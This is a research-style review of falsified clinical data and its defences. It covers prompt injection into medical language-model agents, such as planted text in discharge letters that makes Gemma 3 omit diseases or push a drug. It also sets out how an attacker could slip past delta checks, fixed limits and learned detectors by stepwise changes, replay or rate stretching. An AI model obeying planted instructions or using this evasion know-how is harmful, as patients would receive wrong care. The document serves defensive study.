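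It can't do the same for a false diagnosis. The agent has to read the patient's notes and write a diagnosis to do its job, so an attack that only changes the diagnosis doesn't break any access rules. Kearns concludes that something other than the language model has to verify clinical outputs.

### Tracing claims to evidence

The most successful defence in the exam-question test checks whether the evidence supports the opinions in a record. It runs after the system has given its answer:

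1. A small language model labels each sentence as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A second model looks for judgements that support the system's answer. If there are none, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, a checker compares every judgement with the findings alone, so that a planted opinion cannot serve as evidence for itself.
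4. The software deletes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

The defence cost about $2 per 1,000 records and hardly changed accuracy on questions without planted text. But an attacker who could see the answers and rewrite the planted text up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

The checker can also delete true opinions it cannot confirm. On the hardest questions, adding a true note raised the system's accuracy from 37% to 83%, but with the defence in place accuracy reached only 52%. A specialist's letter is most valuable when it contains information the model lacks, which is also when the checker is most likely to remove it.

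The method accepts the findings as true, so if someone changes a potassium result instead of adding an opinion, the checker will use the false number as evidence. Sakib and colleagues say that such changes have to be checked where the data come from.

A model can also look for evidence outside the record. When Zhou's team let Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and verify its sources, the success rate of attacks on a set of very hard questions fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still failed 40.7% of the time with the same tools.

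Results also varied by model in *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026), which tested agents whose tools returned faulty data from patient records. A safeguard called MedGuard raised the number of correct answers out of 500 from 89 to 130 for Qwen3.5 and from 133 to 187 for GPT-OSS. With plain instructions instead, those models got 108 and 175 right, and the test was too small to establish that MedGuard was better. The other two models showed no clear gain from MedGuard.

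Tracing the claims in a summary also doesn't catch omissions, which can mislead. Hauke and colleagues planted an instruction in 50 discharge letters, which led the model Gemma 3 to write reassuring summaries that omitted the patients' diseases. An automated judge that read only the summaries flagged two of them. Two physicians who rated a sample of the model's answers also flagged almost none of those with omissions.

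The team then used another model to translate Gemma's internal activity into words. From this text, the judge flagged 49 of the 50 cases. The method was much weaker against a different attack, in which planted text made Gemma recommend a particular drug. In the stealthiest version, Gemma recommended the drug in all 50 cases and the judge flagged seven of them.

Hospitals that buy a language model as an online service usually can't inspect its internal activity, but they could compare the diagnoses in the original letter with those in the summary. The automated judge couldn't make this comparison because it wasn't given the letters.

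### Confirming before action

The last safeguard is a clinician's approval. The software shows the clinician the agent's draft order and the text that prompted it, and nothing happens until the clinician agrees. These experiments did not measure how many attacks this would stop. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, for example, no clinician read the advice. Approval can fail, as it did in the London case, where the reviewer noticed the false summary but saved it by accident.

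Conventional rule-based software can support the clinician by comparing the drug with the patient's coded allergy list before the order appears on the screen. Unlike the agent, this software cannot follow an instruction hidden in a note. But the list has to be accurate, and the agent must not have permission to edit it.

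## What clinicians do when the data are false

Clinicians can often see the patient as well as the screen, so they may notice a mismatch before they act on false data. It would be unethical to falsify a sick patient's readings to find out how often this happens, so the closest substitute is a simulation with real nurses and healthy actors.

### Twenty nurses and six false alarms

For *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021) recreated a night shift in a German hospital's training centre. Twenty intensive-care nurses took part, one per session. Each looked after three patients played by actors. A professional nurse who was in on the experiment played a colleague with three more patients, who existed only on the central station. The participants thought the study was about improving workflows.

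While the participant was refilling one patient's blood thinner, the monitor of another patient, supposedly an 89-year-old recovering from a heart attack, sounded an alarm for critically low blood pressure. About a minute and a half later a second monitor did the same, then a third, and finally all six showed critically low values. The bedside screens and the central station showed the same false values.

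All three actors behaved as if they felt well. A manual cuff and stethoscope lay beside the first patient's bed, and anyone who used them got a normal reading. If a nurse gave a drug to raise the blood pressure, the number on the screen stayed low but the actor began to complain of headache and dizziness.

Twelve nurses eventually rejected the readings and stopped treating the patients for low blood pressure, and ten of them planned to call technical support. Four others stopped treatment out of confusion or frustration, without clearly rejecting the readings. The remaining four continued the treatment, which would have harmed real patients.

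The timing is more worrying than the total, because none of the 20 nurses rejected the readings while only one, two or three patients were affected. An attacker who wanted to harm one patient would have no reason to set off six alarms. However, the first three stages lasted only about four minutes altogether, and with more time some nurses might have realised the readings were false.

The nurses also had help from the colleague, who gave hints to all but one of them and told all eight who failed that something might be wrong with the monitoring system. At least six of the 12 who succeeded did not need such a strong hint. Only five nurses measured a blood pressure by hand, and one of them said that something was wrong with the devices but then gave up. Another nurse wondered aloud whether "somebody is messing with us", the only suggestion of deliberate manipulation that the researchers report.

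The participants all worked at one hospital and knew they were in a simulation. It is normal for a patient in a training exercise to look healthy, so the actors' healthy appearance was weaker evidence against the monitors than a real patient's would be. But the researchers deliberately made the last stage extreme, and none of the nurses had experienced anything like it.

In that last stage, the successful nurses talked more with patients and their colleague, and spent more time at the central station. Willing and colleagues want training to encourage these habits. That is sensible, but the habits may not explain their success, since a nurse who already doubts the monitor has good reason to talk to the patient.

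### Wrong advice with the true data in view

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, acting on a system's wrong advice and overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag. Several experiments have measured the first form by giving clinicians advice that the researchers knew was wrong.

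Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. These patients may need antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, depending on the cause. An AI model scored how likely each cause was.

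*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

| Task | Comparison | Score in the comparison | Score with wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
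| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Respiratory failure | No advice | 62% | 50% |
| Six written cases | Correct advice throughout | 84.9% | 73.3% (half the advice wrong) |

The mammogram figures look the worst partly because the radiologists in the comparison had correct suggestions, so the fall combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice. Jabbour's team isolated the harm by comparing clinicians' performance with their own performance without AI. In Pakistan, the loss on the three flawed cases was probably larger than the average suggests, because the other three recommendations were sound. The Pakistani doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. About 70% chose to consult ChatGPT, according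 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Wrong AI scores lowered the accuracy of Jabbour's participants even though they had read the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results and looked at the chest X-ray before the scores appeared. The experiment can't show how much the data helped, because no group saw the scores without the data. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that adding explanations to AI advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

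These experiments probably understate the danger from a falsified feed, because their participants had true data that contradicted the wrong advice. If someone changes a creatinine result from 1.0 to 3.0, the doctor sees a warning to reduce the dose and a high creatinine that supports it. The doctor would be in the position of Jabbour's participants only if the attacker altered the data on the way to the model and left the record alone.

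Wrong advice can also mislead when it appears to come from a person rather than a computer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. A false dialysis entry from a respected surgeon might therefore be at least as persuasive as a false score.

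### How often wrong advice changes a right answer

Counting how often clinicians agree with wrong advice can overstate its influence, because they might have made the same mistakes alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's error, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a right diagnosis to the model's wrong one.

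Twelve out of 5,264 is very few, but most of the 5,264 came with correct advice. Among the 120 with wrong advice, the pathologists could have been right on their own in at most 39, made up of the 12 that changed and the 27 in which the final diagnosis didn't match the AI's error. So when the advice was wrong, at least 31% of their correct diagnoses changed to match the AI's error. The 31% is more relevant to an attack, because the attacker decides when the advice is wrong. Some of the 12 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, though, since pathologists also went from right to wrong in 20 cases without adopting an AI error.

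In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. In 38 of those cases, about 7% of all assessments, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The 560 assessments include those in which the advice was correct or agreed with the expert. Time pressure did not make switches to a wrong answer more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

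Warnings can help. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light checks ChatGPT's reasoning, but if the patient's record contained a false potassium result, all four models would reason from it, and the light could well be green.

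### Wrong feeds with no attacker

Accidents show the effects of false data in working hospitals rather than in simulations. *Unintended adverse consequences of a clinical decision support system* (Stone, 2017) describes two faults that began in external systems supplying data to a CDS system. One arose because people did not know how an external pharmacy system categorised its data, and the other followed a change of laboratory instrument.

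Albert (2020) explains the laboratory fault. An alert checked whether emergency patients with a heart attack had received aspirin. One of its triggers was a result above 0.5 for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle. The laboratory changed how it reported undetectable troponin, from 0.1 to "less than 0.01". The rule treated the "less than" sign as a very large number, so patients with the most reassuring results set off the alert. The investigation began after emergency doctors complained that the alert was firing too often.

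*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* describes a similar fault at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The hospital's CDS system relied on an external service to identify antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin. After a server restarted, the service listed no drugs in that group. An alert then recommended an antiplatelet drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were already taking one. Users reported the problem almost immediately, but the hospital took 19 days to fix it, during which the alert fired about 69,600 more times than expected.

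In both hospitals the doctors could see that the alert was wrong, because the patient's troponin was undetectable or aspirin was already on the drug list. Doctors have no such clue when a risk score is slightly wrong. QRISK2 is a formula that doctors in England use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. In April 2016 the software company TPP found errors in the version built into SystmOne, its record system for general practices. Scores going back to 2009 may have been wrong.

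The formula was sound. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that TPP's version left out some diagnosis codes and mistranslated others from one coding system to another. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. In *In full*, NHS England's letter to those practices, David Geddes explained that the errors arose when the software filled in the calculator from the patient's record. Scores were unaffected when doctors cleared the form and typed in the data themselves. Fetching data automatically, which is the remedy for mistyped D-dimer results, caused these errors.

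Scores could be too high or too low, but the MHRA (2016), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, judged the overall risk to patients to be low. The typical error was small and mattered mainly for patients near the threshold for offering statins, which was a 20% risk until 2014 and 10% after that. TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to have crossed a treatment threshold. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the regulator would also examine whether the tool had stayed in use too long after the problems emerged.

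A doctor can't tell by looking at a patient that the risk is 11% instead of 9%. That helps explain how the fault could last seven years in thousands of practices, and it would also help an attacker who shifted scores by a few points.

### Why a missing alert is harder to notice

The antiplatelet fault was one of four that the researchers investigated at Brigham and Women's. Two produced false alerts and two stopped true ones.

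| Cause | Effect | How people found it | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software upgrade | False reminders of many kinds | Users' reports | A few days |
| Failed drug-group service | False antiplatelet alerts | Users' reports | 19 days |
| New code for the heart drug amiodarone | No thyroid-test reminder for patients who started the drug after the change | By chance, during a demonstration | Over three years |
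| Two stray conditions in a rule | No lead-test reminder for two-year-olds | Researchers' graphs, after the reminder had resumed | 850 days |

The upgrade led the software to recommend mammograms for a two-month-old boy, which any doctor would question. The amiodarone fault was nearly invisible because patients already on the drug kept the old code and still got their reminders. The total number of reminders therefore fell slowly, as new patients replaced them. The researchers estimate that about 9,800 thyroid reminders and 177,000 lead-test reminders failed to appear, though many would have been repeats for the same patient.

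A false alert gives the doctor specific information about a patient to check. Doctors can notice a missing alert only if they already know it was due, in which case they need it less. False alerts also annoy people, who then complain, so a hospital that waits for complaints will mostly hear about false alerts. In the accompanying survey of 29 hospital informatics chiefs, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users and only six from reviewing CDS performance reports.

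In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017), Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues looked for faulty alerts without waiting for complaints. They plotted how often each of 226 alerts had fired over five years at a university hospital in Oregon, and an expert picked out 21 with odd patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and the team could not explain the other nine.

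Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions, and three of these had silenced an alert wholly or partly:

- A reminder to give flu vaccine before discharge was missing for two whole winters, because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave.
- A warning about cancer patients with no recorded height, which doctors need for chemotherapy doses, stopped after the hospital discontinued the department's entry in the software.
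- An alert about a blood thinner almost disappeared after routine maintenance of the drug list.

The fourth malfunction at least doubled the number of alerts about antiplatelet drugs, and nobody reported that either. A false alert is therefore easier to notice only if it is absurd or frequent enough to stand out. All four malfunctions came from how staff maintained the rules and lists, not from an external feed, so Stone's cases are not typical of every hospital.

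Counting alerts works for faults that affect many patients, but it would probably miss an attack on one patient. Suppose an alert fires about 200 times a month. That number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200). One of the Oregon team's statistical tests flags a count more than three standard deviations from the average, so about 42 alerts would have to disappear before the test flagged the change, but an attacker who lowers one patient's potassium result removes only one.

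Clinicians may also be reassured when a system shows no score or alert. Jabbour's team tested a version of their AI that withheld its wrong scores and displayed a message that it was leaving the decision to the clinician. Accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than they did without AI. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. A suppressed alert comes with no such message, so a clinician has even less reason to look again.

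### How many outside attacks are confirmed

Willing and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had observed an attacker falsifying monitor readings to cause wrong medical decisions. Later statements are narrower. The FDA knew of no harm from the Contec flaws, and Ugwuabonyi and Perkins call real attacks uncommon. None of these sources contains a confirmed case of an outsider falsifying clinical data and harming a patient. But they are not a systematic search of incidents since 2021, so a recent case may exist. In the confirmed cases, such as the German transplant centres, insiders falsified the data.

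How much the lack of reports proves depends on how likely people are to recognise an attack. If each of n attacks has an independent chance q of leading to a public report, then

P(no reports) = (1 − q)^n

If each attack has a 50% chance of being reported, five attacks would all go unreported only 3% of the time, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that attacks are very rare. If the chance is 1%, 50 attacks would all go unreported 60% of the time.

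Nobody knows q, but the accidents suggest that it is low for a subtle attack. At Brigham and Women's, the log of changes to the lead-test rule was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. They never learned why someone had added the stray conditions. In Oregon, the record system overwrote old versions of the rules, which made past changes hard to trace. Willing and colleagues accept that a technical malfunction could in theory imitate even their six-monitor attack, though they think it very unlikely. A single wrong potassium result has many innocent explanations, and laboratory staff will normally check for a mislabelled tube before considering an intruder.

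The chance that an attack is reported also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who falsifies data to extort money has to tell the hospital, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence against this kind of extortion than against secret harm. Insiders, unlike outsiders, also risk being reported by a colleague on the ward.

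## Checking whether values are plausible

Clinicians often miss a value that is only slightly wrong, so it makes sense for software to test the data before anyone acts on them. Hospital laboratories already do this to catch mislabelled tubes and faulty analysers. A plausibility check compares a value with a reference, such as a fixed limit, the patient's last result, another measurement or a model's prediction. It works the same way whoever supplied the value, so it can expose an authorised insider's false entry, which a digital signature would let through. However, a false value will pass the check if it looks ordinary.

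### Fixed limits

The simplest check accepts a value x if it lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

L ≤ x ≤ U

Intensive-care patients can have very abnormal values, so the limits have to be wide. For bedside monitors, *DSTAN-Med* uses 20 to 300 beats per minute for heart rate, 50 to 260 mmHg for systolic blood pressure and 32.0 to 42.5 °C for temperature. These limits catch a temperature typed as 375 instead of 37.5, but they would accept the 80 and 180 beats per minute that McAfee sent to a central station. A yes/no entry such as "on dialysis" has no range to check.

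Laboratories also use narrower limits to decide which results a person should look at. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the software at a Turkish university hospital whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software releases a result automatically if it passes every rule, and otherwise sends it to a specialist. A potassium result, for example, must be within the normal range to be released automatically. The software released 71% of results automatically.

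This arrangement works well for accidental errors, but it helps an attacker who wants to hide an illness. If someone changes a potassium result from 6.4 to 4.4 between the analyser and the laboratory's software, the software releases the false result without human review, whereas a specialist would have reviewed the true one.

### Change since the last value

A delta check compares a result with the patient's previous one. The Turkish laboratory flags a result if it has changed by more than

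limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_W²)

CV_A is the analyser's own variation and CV_W is the normal variation within a healthy person, both in per cent. The √2 accounts for variation in both results, and the factor 1.96 sets the limit so that about 5% of results from stable patients will exceed it by chance. For potassium, the combined variation is about 5.2%, which gives a limit of 14.4%. For creatinine, the limit is 17.9%.

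A creatinine result that jumped from 1.0 to 3.0 would fail this check. But the software compares each result only with the last recorded one, so an attacker who controls the feed can raise the value in steps. With increases of just under 17.9%, the attacker can get from 1.0 to 3.0 in seven results without raising a flag.

A delta check can also accept the false value and stop the true one. If the patient's potassium was 4.2 three days ago, the false 4.4 is a rise of 5% and passes, while the true 6.4 is a rise of 52% and is stopped.

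Hospital patients' test results change faster than healthy people's, because the patients are ill and being treated. In *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021) therefore set limits from the actual changes in inpatients' results at a Barcelona hospital. They chose limits that would fail the largest 5% of falls and the largest 5% of rises, which were −19% and +22% for potassium and −25% and +40% for creatinine. These wider limits avoid many pointless reviews, but they also let an attacker raise a reported creatinine from 1.0 to 3.0 in four results instead of seven.

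They then applied the limits to 43 reports that the laboratory knew to be wrong. In 31 cases fluid from a drip had contaminated the sample, and in the other 12 the tube had the wrong patient's name. The potassium limit alone caught 64% of the reports that included potassium, and all the limits together caught all 43. This result overstates how well the limits detect errors, because the collection contained only errors that the laboratory's existing checks had already found, which excluded wrong results that looked plausible.

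Combining limits also produces more false flags. If a report contained five unrelated tests and each had a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, 41% of correct reports would have at least one false flag. The real share is lower because blood values tend to move together, but it is still more than 10%. A delta check needs an earlier result from the same patient, and in Barcelona only 55% of potassium results had one.

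### Agreement between measurements

Some measurements constrain each other, and an attacker who changes one may not know which others have to change with it. For example, direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't be higher than the total, and the Turkish software stops any report where it is. The software also stops reports with a potassium above 7 and a low calcium, because this combination suggests that a chemical from the wrong kind of tube got into the sample.

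Less exact relationships can help too. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, should roughly fit the patient's glucose readings. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*, a review, describes an experiment by Strylewicz and Doctor, who added errors to one of the two values in diabetes-trial data and built a probability model to find the mismatches. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives an altered case a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model achieved 0.79 and the best laboratory expert 0.73.

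Their errors in HbA1c were one percentage point. The 2023 attack on a Siemens analyser lowered the result by about 2.3 points, so a comparison with glucose would have been more likely to expose it. The comparison would fail if the attacker also changed the glucose result.

For a patient on a monitor, the usual comparison is between the heart rate from the ECG and the pulse rate from the oximeter on the finger:

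r = (rate from the ECG) − (rate from the oximeter)

The software compares the heart rate from the ECG with the pulse rate from the oximeter and raises a flag if they are far apart. If someone changes the ECG feed from 80 to 180 beats per minute and leaves the oximeter alone, the difference is 100. A finer version also checks timing, because each heartbeat should reach the finger as a pulse a fraction of a second later. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) reports that Cai and Venkatasubramanian used blood pressure measured inside an artery to detect changes in the shape of the ECG, and were right more than 90% of the time, even for subtle changes. Their method relies on the blood pressure signal being genuine.

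Disagreement between the two rates doesn't prove an attack. It can also come from a loose electrode, a cold finger, or a heart rhythm in which some beats are too weak to reach the finger. An attacker who controls both signals can keep r at zero.

### Checking MELD requests in Leipzig

The best example of such checks in routine use concerns the dialysis entries behind the German transplant scandal. University Hospital Leipzig, one of the four centres with serious violations, introduced a special procedure for MELD scores in November 2012. Hunold, Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver*, report the results. The procedure worked like this:

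1. The doctor ordered all three blood tests together and stated whether the patient was on dialysis or taking blood thinners.
2. A laboratory physician, who did not belong to the transplant team, compared the results with the patient's earlier ones and with other signs of liver function.
3. If something did not fit, the laboratory checked the patient's record and asked the doctor who had sent the sample.
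4. The transplant office checked the dialysis unit's records before reporting the score to Eurotransplant.

Dialysis can explain a single creatinine of 1.0 in a patient whose kidneys have failed, but a series of results is more informative. Creatinine drops after each session and climbs again before the next, so a value that stays at 1.0 for a week suggests that the kidneys are working.

Over six years, the laboratory received 7,270 requests for 1,494 patients, and 193 requests (2.7%) failed its criteria. It could correct 48 of these and did not report the other 145, mostly because the samples were unusable or blood thinners had distorted the clotting test. In seven cases the blood came from the wrong patient.

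The laboratory changed the dialysis entry from "yes" to "no" in 30 requests. In 22 of them, the blood values were inconsistent with dialysis, and the doctors said they had made a mistake in the order. In the other eight, the patient had received dialysis, but too little or the wrong kind to count. The corrections lowered the median score from 33.0 to 22.5, which would move a patient many places down the list. In four other requests, the laboratory changed "no" to "yes".

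Ordinary slips would produce this pattern of 30 errors in the patient's favour and four against, because far more patients were off dialysis than on it. The 30 errors are about 0.5% of the requests for patients who were not on dialysis, and the four are about 0.7% of the requests for patients who were.

Hunold and colleagues found no deliberate misreporting. The check may have deterred it, because doctors knew that someone outside their department would compare the entry with the blood results. But the study can't separate that effect from several others. The check began a few months after the scandal broke, when Germany was also introducing regular audits and a new criminal offence. Doctors at Leipzig had just seen their own hospital investigated, and the study didn't compare Leipzig with a hospital that lacked the check.

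The finding also depends partly on the doctors' own explanations. When the laboratory asked about a wrong entry, a doctor who had lied would presumably have called it a mistake, just as an honest one would. A lie that fitted the blood results would not have prompted a question. Such a lie is easiest to tell about a patient whose kidneys are already failing, although a false entry gains that patient fewer points.

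Hunold and colleagues believe their procedure would very probably have exposed the violations of 2012, but they did not test this on the old cases. It seems likely that the procedure would expose invented dialysis in patients with healthy kidneys, and the transplant office's check of the dialysis records would catch many of the rest. The study is much stronger evidence about honest errors, since without the procedure 30 patients would have had inflated scores, whatever the reason.

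### Detectors that learn what normal looks like

Nobody can write a rule for every way in which vital signs should fit together. Many researchers therefore train a model on ordinary recordings until it can reproduce or predict them. If x is the recording and x̂ is what the model expected, the check raises a flag when the difference is too large:

‖x − x̂‖ > τ

The threshold τ sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

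*DSTAN-Med*, published in May 2026, instead learns from labelled examples of attacks. Its neural network takes six signals over 15 time steps as input. One part compares the signals with each other, and another tracks how they change over time. No public collection of real attacks on medical sensors exists, so the researchers inserted four kinds of false data into genuine recordings: a single false reading, a stuck value, a gradual drift and a constant offset. They changed one signal at a time.

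The table gives results for the mildest attacks, such as offsets of half to one standard deviation. TranAD is the best of the older detectors in the comparison.

| Recordings | Attacks caught by DSTAN-Med | Attacks caught by TranAD | DSTAN-Med alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vital signs of 3,643 intensive-care patients | 73.3% | 65.6% | 87.6% |
| 22,317 continuous intensive-care recordings | 72.5% | 64.2% | 86.8% |
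| 15 healthy people with wearable sensors | 68.2% | 60.8% | 84.4% |

The last step is a filter that cancels an alarm if every signal is within its fixed limits and none has changed too fast since the previous reading. These limits are too loose to support the researchers' claim that an attacker who doesn't know the patient's exact condition can't stay within them and still mislead anyone. They allow the heart rate to change by 5 beats per minute between readings, and the continuous recordings had 25 readings a second. An attacker could therefore lower a true rate of 150 to 130 in four readings, or less than a fifth of a second. This would silence a tachycardia alarm set at 140, and the filter would then cancel any alarm the network raised.

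The paper reports that the filter made alarms more reliable and removed almost no detections. That is hard to reconcile with the rule as described. A mild offset usually leaves a heart rate well within 20 to 300 beats per minute, so the filter should have cancelled many correct alarms.

In August 2026 Ugwuabonyi and Perkins published much less encouraging results with their test set, IoMT-SecAlarmBench. They used 627 intensive-care recordings that contained both an ECG and an oximeter signal, and altered a few seconds at a time. They tested six general detectors that learn from normal data and one that compares the timing of the two signals, but did not test DSTAN-Med.

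They also measured whether each attack mattered. Their reference monitor sounds an alarm only if both signals warrant one, a common way to avoid false alarms. The table shows attacks on the oximeter signal alone. Its ranges cover the six learned detectors, which were set to allow false alarms on about 10% of normal windows.

| Change to the oximeter signal | Attacks detected | Alarms silenced |
| --- | --- | --- |
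| Replay of an earlier recording | 10–20% | 38% |
| Sustained false values within plausible limits | 38–68% | 23% |
| Sustained false values outside those limits | 89–98% | 45% |

The figures for silenced alarms in the last two rows also include attacks with very short spikes, which were hard to detect but seldom affected an alarm.

Replay is so hard to detect because the replayed signal is real. When only the oximeter is attacked, its pulses should stop matching the heartbeats on the ECG, but natural variation in timing was large enough to hide two seconds of replay even from the detector built to look for it.

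Two attacks kept the ECG and the oximeter consistent with each other. The replay attack replaced the current segment of both signals with an earlier one, taken from the same time in each. The rate-change attack stretched or compressed four seconds of both signals, so that the heart seemed to beat up to 35% slower or faster. None of the seven detectors did meaningfully better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55 for the replay and 0.49 to 0.54 for the rate change. The replay silenced 48% of the alarms, and the rate change silenced 24%.

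Those last two figures are rough, because the reference monitor had sounded an alarm in only 47 of the untouched windows used for this comparison. It also missed many true emergencies even without an attack. The researchers did not tune the detectors, and each detector examined only ten seconds at a time. An attacker hiding an emergency for an hour would have to sustain the deception, which would give software more data to examine. For example, a monitor that stored earlier recordings could search them for repeats.

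### Why the test attacks decide the score

The two papers are consistent. Every attack used to test DSTAN-Med changed one signal and left five genuine ones that could expose the change, and the network's training included all four kinds of attack. Its 73% detection rate applies to those attacks and is weak evidence of how well it would detect an attacker who replays all six signals together. *DSTAN-Med* acknowledges that coordinated attacks still need testing.

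An average can hide the same problem within a single test. Across the 38 kinds of coordinated attack in IoMT-SecAlarmBench, the learned detectors had respectable AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.85. They failed on the six kinds that were replays or rate changes. A real attacker who had read the paper would use one of these, but six kinds out of 38 hardly affect the average.

Both papers also fixed their attacks in advance, so neither tested an attacker who watches which changes set off the detector and adjusts. A hospital comparing products should therefore ask for the detection rate on each kind of attack, and give the most weight to the lowest rate among attacks that silence alarms.

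### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Even an excellent detector runs into trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose one record in 100,000 has been altered, and a detector catches 95% of altered records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 10 million records, 100 are altered and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 sound ones. In general, if s is the share of attacks caught, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of records that are altered,

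false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (s × p)

Here that is 0.01 × 0.99999 / (0.95 × 0.00001), or about 1,050.

For a laboratory with 270,000 results a month, this means about 2,700 false alarms and two or three true ones. At ten minutes per alarm, investigating them would take about 450 hours. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely help. To have one false alarm for each true one, the laboratory would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 105,000.

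The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how often people falsify clinical data. But the same effect appears with errors whose frequency is better known. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, trained a model to recognise blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. In a test where about half the samples were swapped, roughly 94% of its alarms were correct. At a more realistic rate of one swap in 200, with the model set to catch 80% of swaps, about 17% would be correct. The researchers warn that so many false alarms could lead staff to ignore the valid ones.

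DSTAN-Med's 87.6% needs the same adjustment. In the published procedure, a new attack had a 5% chance of starting at each unaltered time step, so a window of 15 steps had at least a 54% chance of containing one. For 87.6% of its alarms to be correct, the detector must have flagged at least about 12% of the unaltered windows. If a hospital used the same setting and one window in 100,000 were altered, it would get more than 16,000 false alarms for each true one.

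A second check on the flagged records would cut the false alarms for each true one from 1,050 to about 11, if it has the same error rates as the first and the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Together they would still catch 90% of the attacks. The second check has to use different evidence for its mistakes to be unrelated to those of the first.

Checks also work better on a small group of important entries. Leipzig's laboratory received about three MELD requests a day, and one failed the check about every 11 days, so a physician had time to investigate each failure. Roughly 5% of the "yes" entries for dialysis were wrong. A check on every potassium result in the hospital would cover many more entries, and a smaller share of them would be wrong.

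Catching honest errors can also justify part of the effort. A laboratory that already checks for swapped tubes gets some protection against falsified results for little extra work, even if it never finds an attacker.

### When a check fails

A flagged value needs another look. In the meantime, the software can withhold its advice, show it with a warning, or ask for a new measurement.

Withholding a flagged value can cause the same harm as an attack. Suppose this time that nobody has altered the data for the heart patient whose potassium has risen from 4.2 to 6.4. The delta check flags the 52% rise. If the software then discards the new value and uses the old one, it won't warn the doctor against spironolactone. A better response is to show 6.4 as unconfirmed, keep the drug warning and ask for another sample. Waiting an hour for the repeat test does this patient little harm.

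The right response to a suspect value depends on what happens if it is true and what happens if it is false. A very low potassium reading calls for intravenous potassium, which is dangerous if the reading is wrong, so it is usually safer to repeat the test first unless the patient is in immediate danger. A collapsing blood pressure needs a faster check, which a nurse can do with a manual cuff in about a minute. An insulin controller that detects a suspect sensor reading could stop giving extra doses and prompt the wearer to test their blood.

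Laboratories apply similar reasoning to critical values, the results that call for urgent action. The Croatian guidance in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* says that software should not release these results automatically, and that a person should validate them and report them to the clinician immediately.

Measuring again by a different route gives the best evidence. *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) describes a laboratory where a growing number of magnesium results failed the delta check. The increase prompted staff to investigate. They suspended the test, ran samples on another analyser, and found that the first had been reading too high, in one case by 147%. No single failed check would have proved this.

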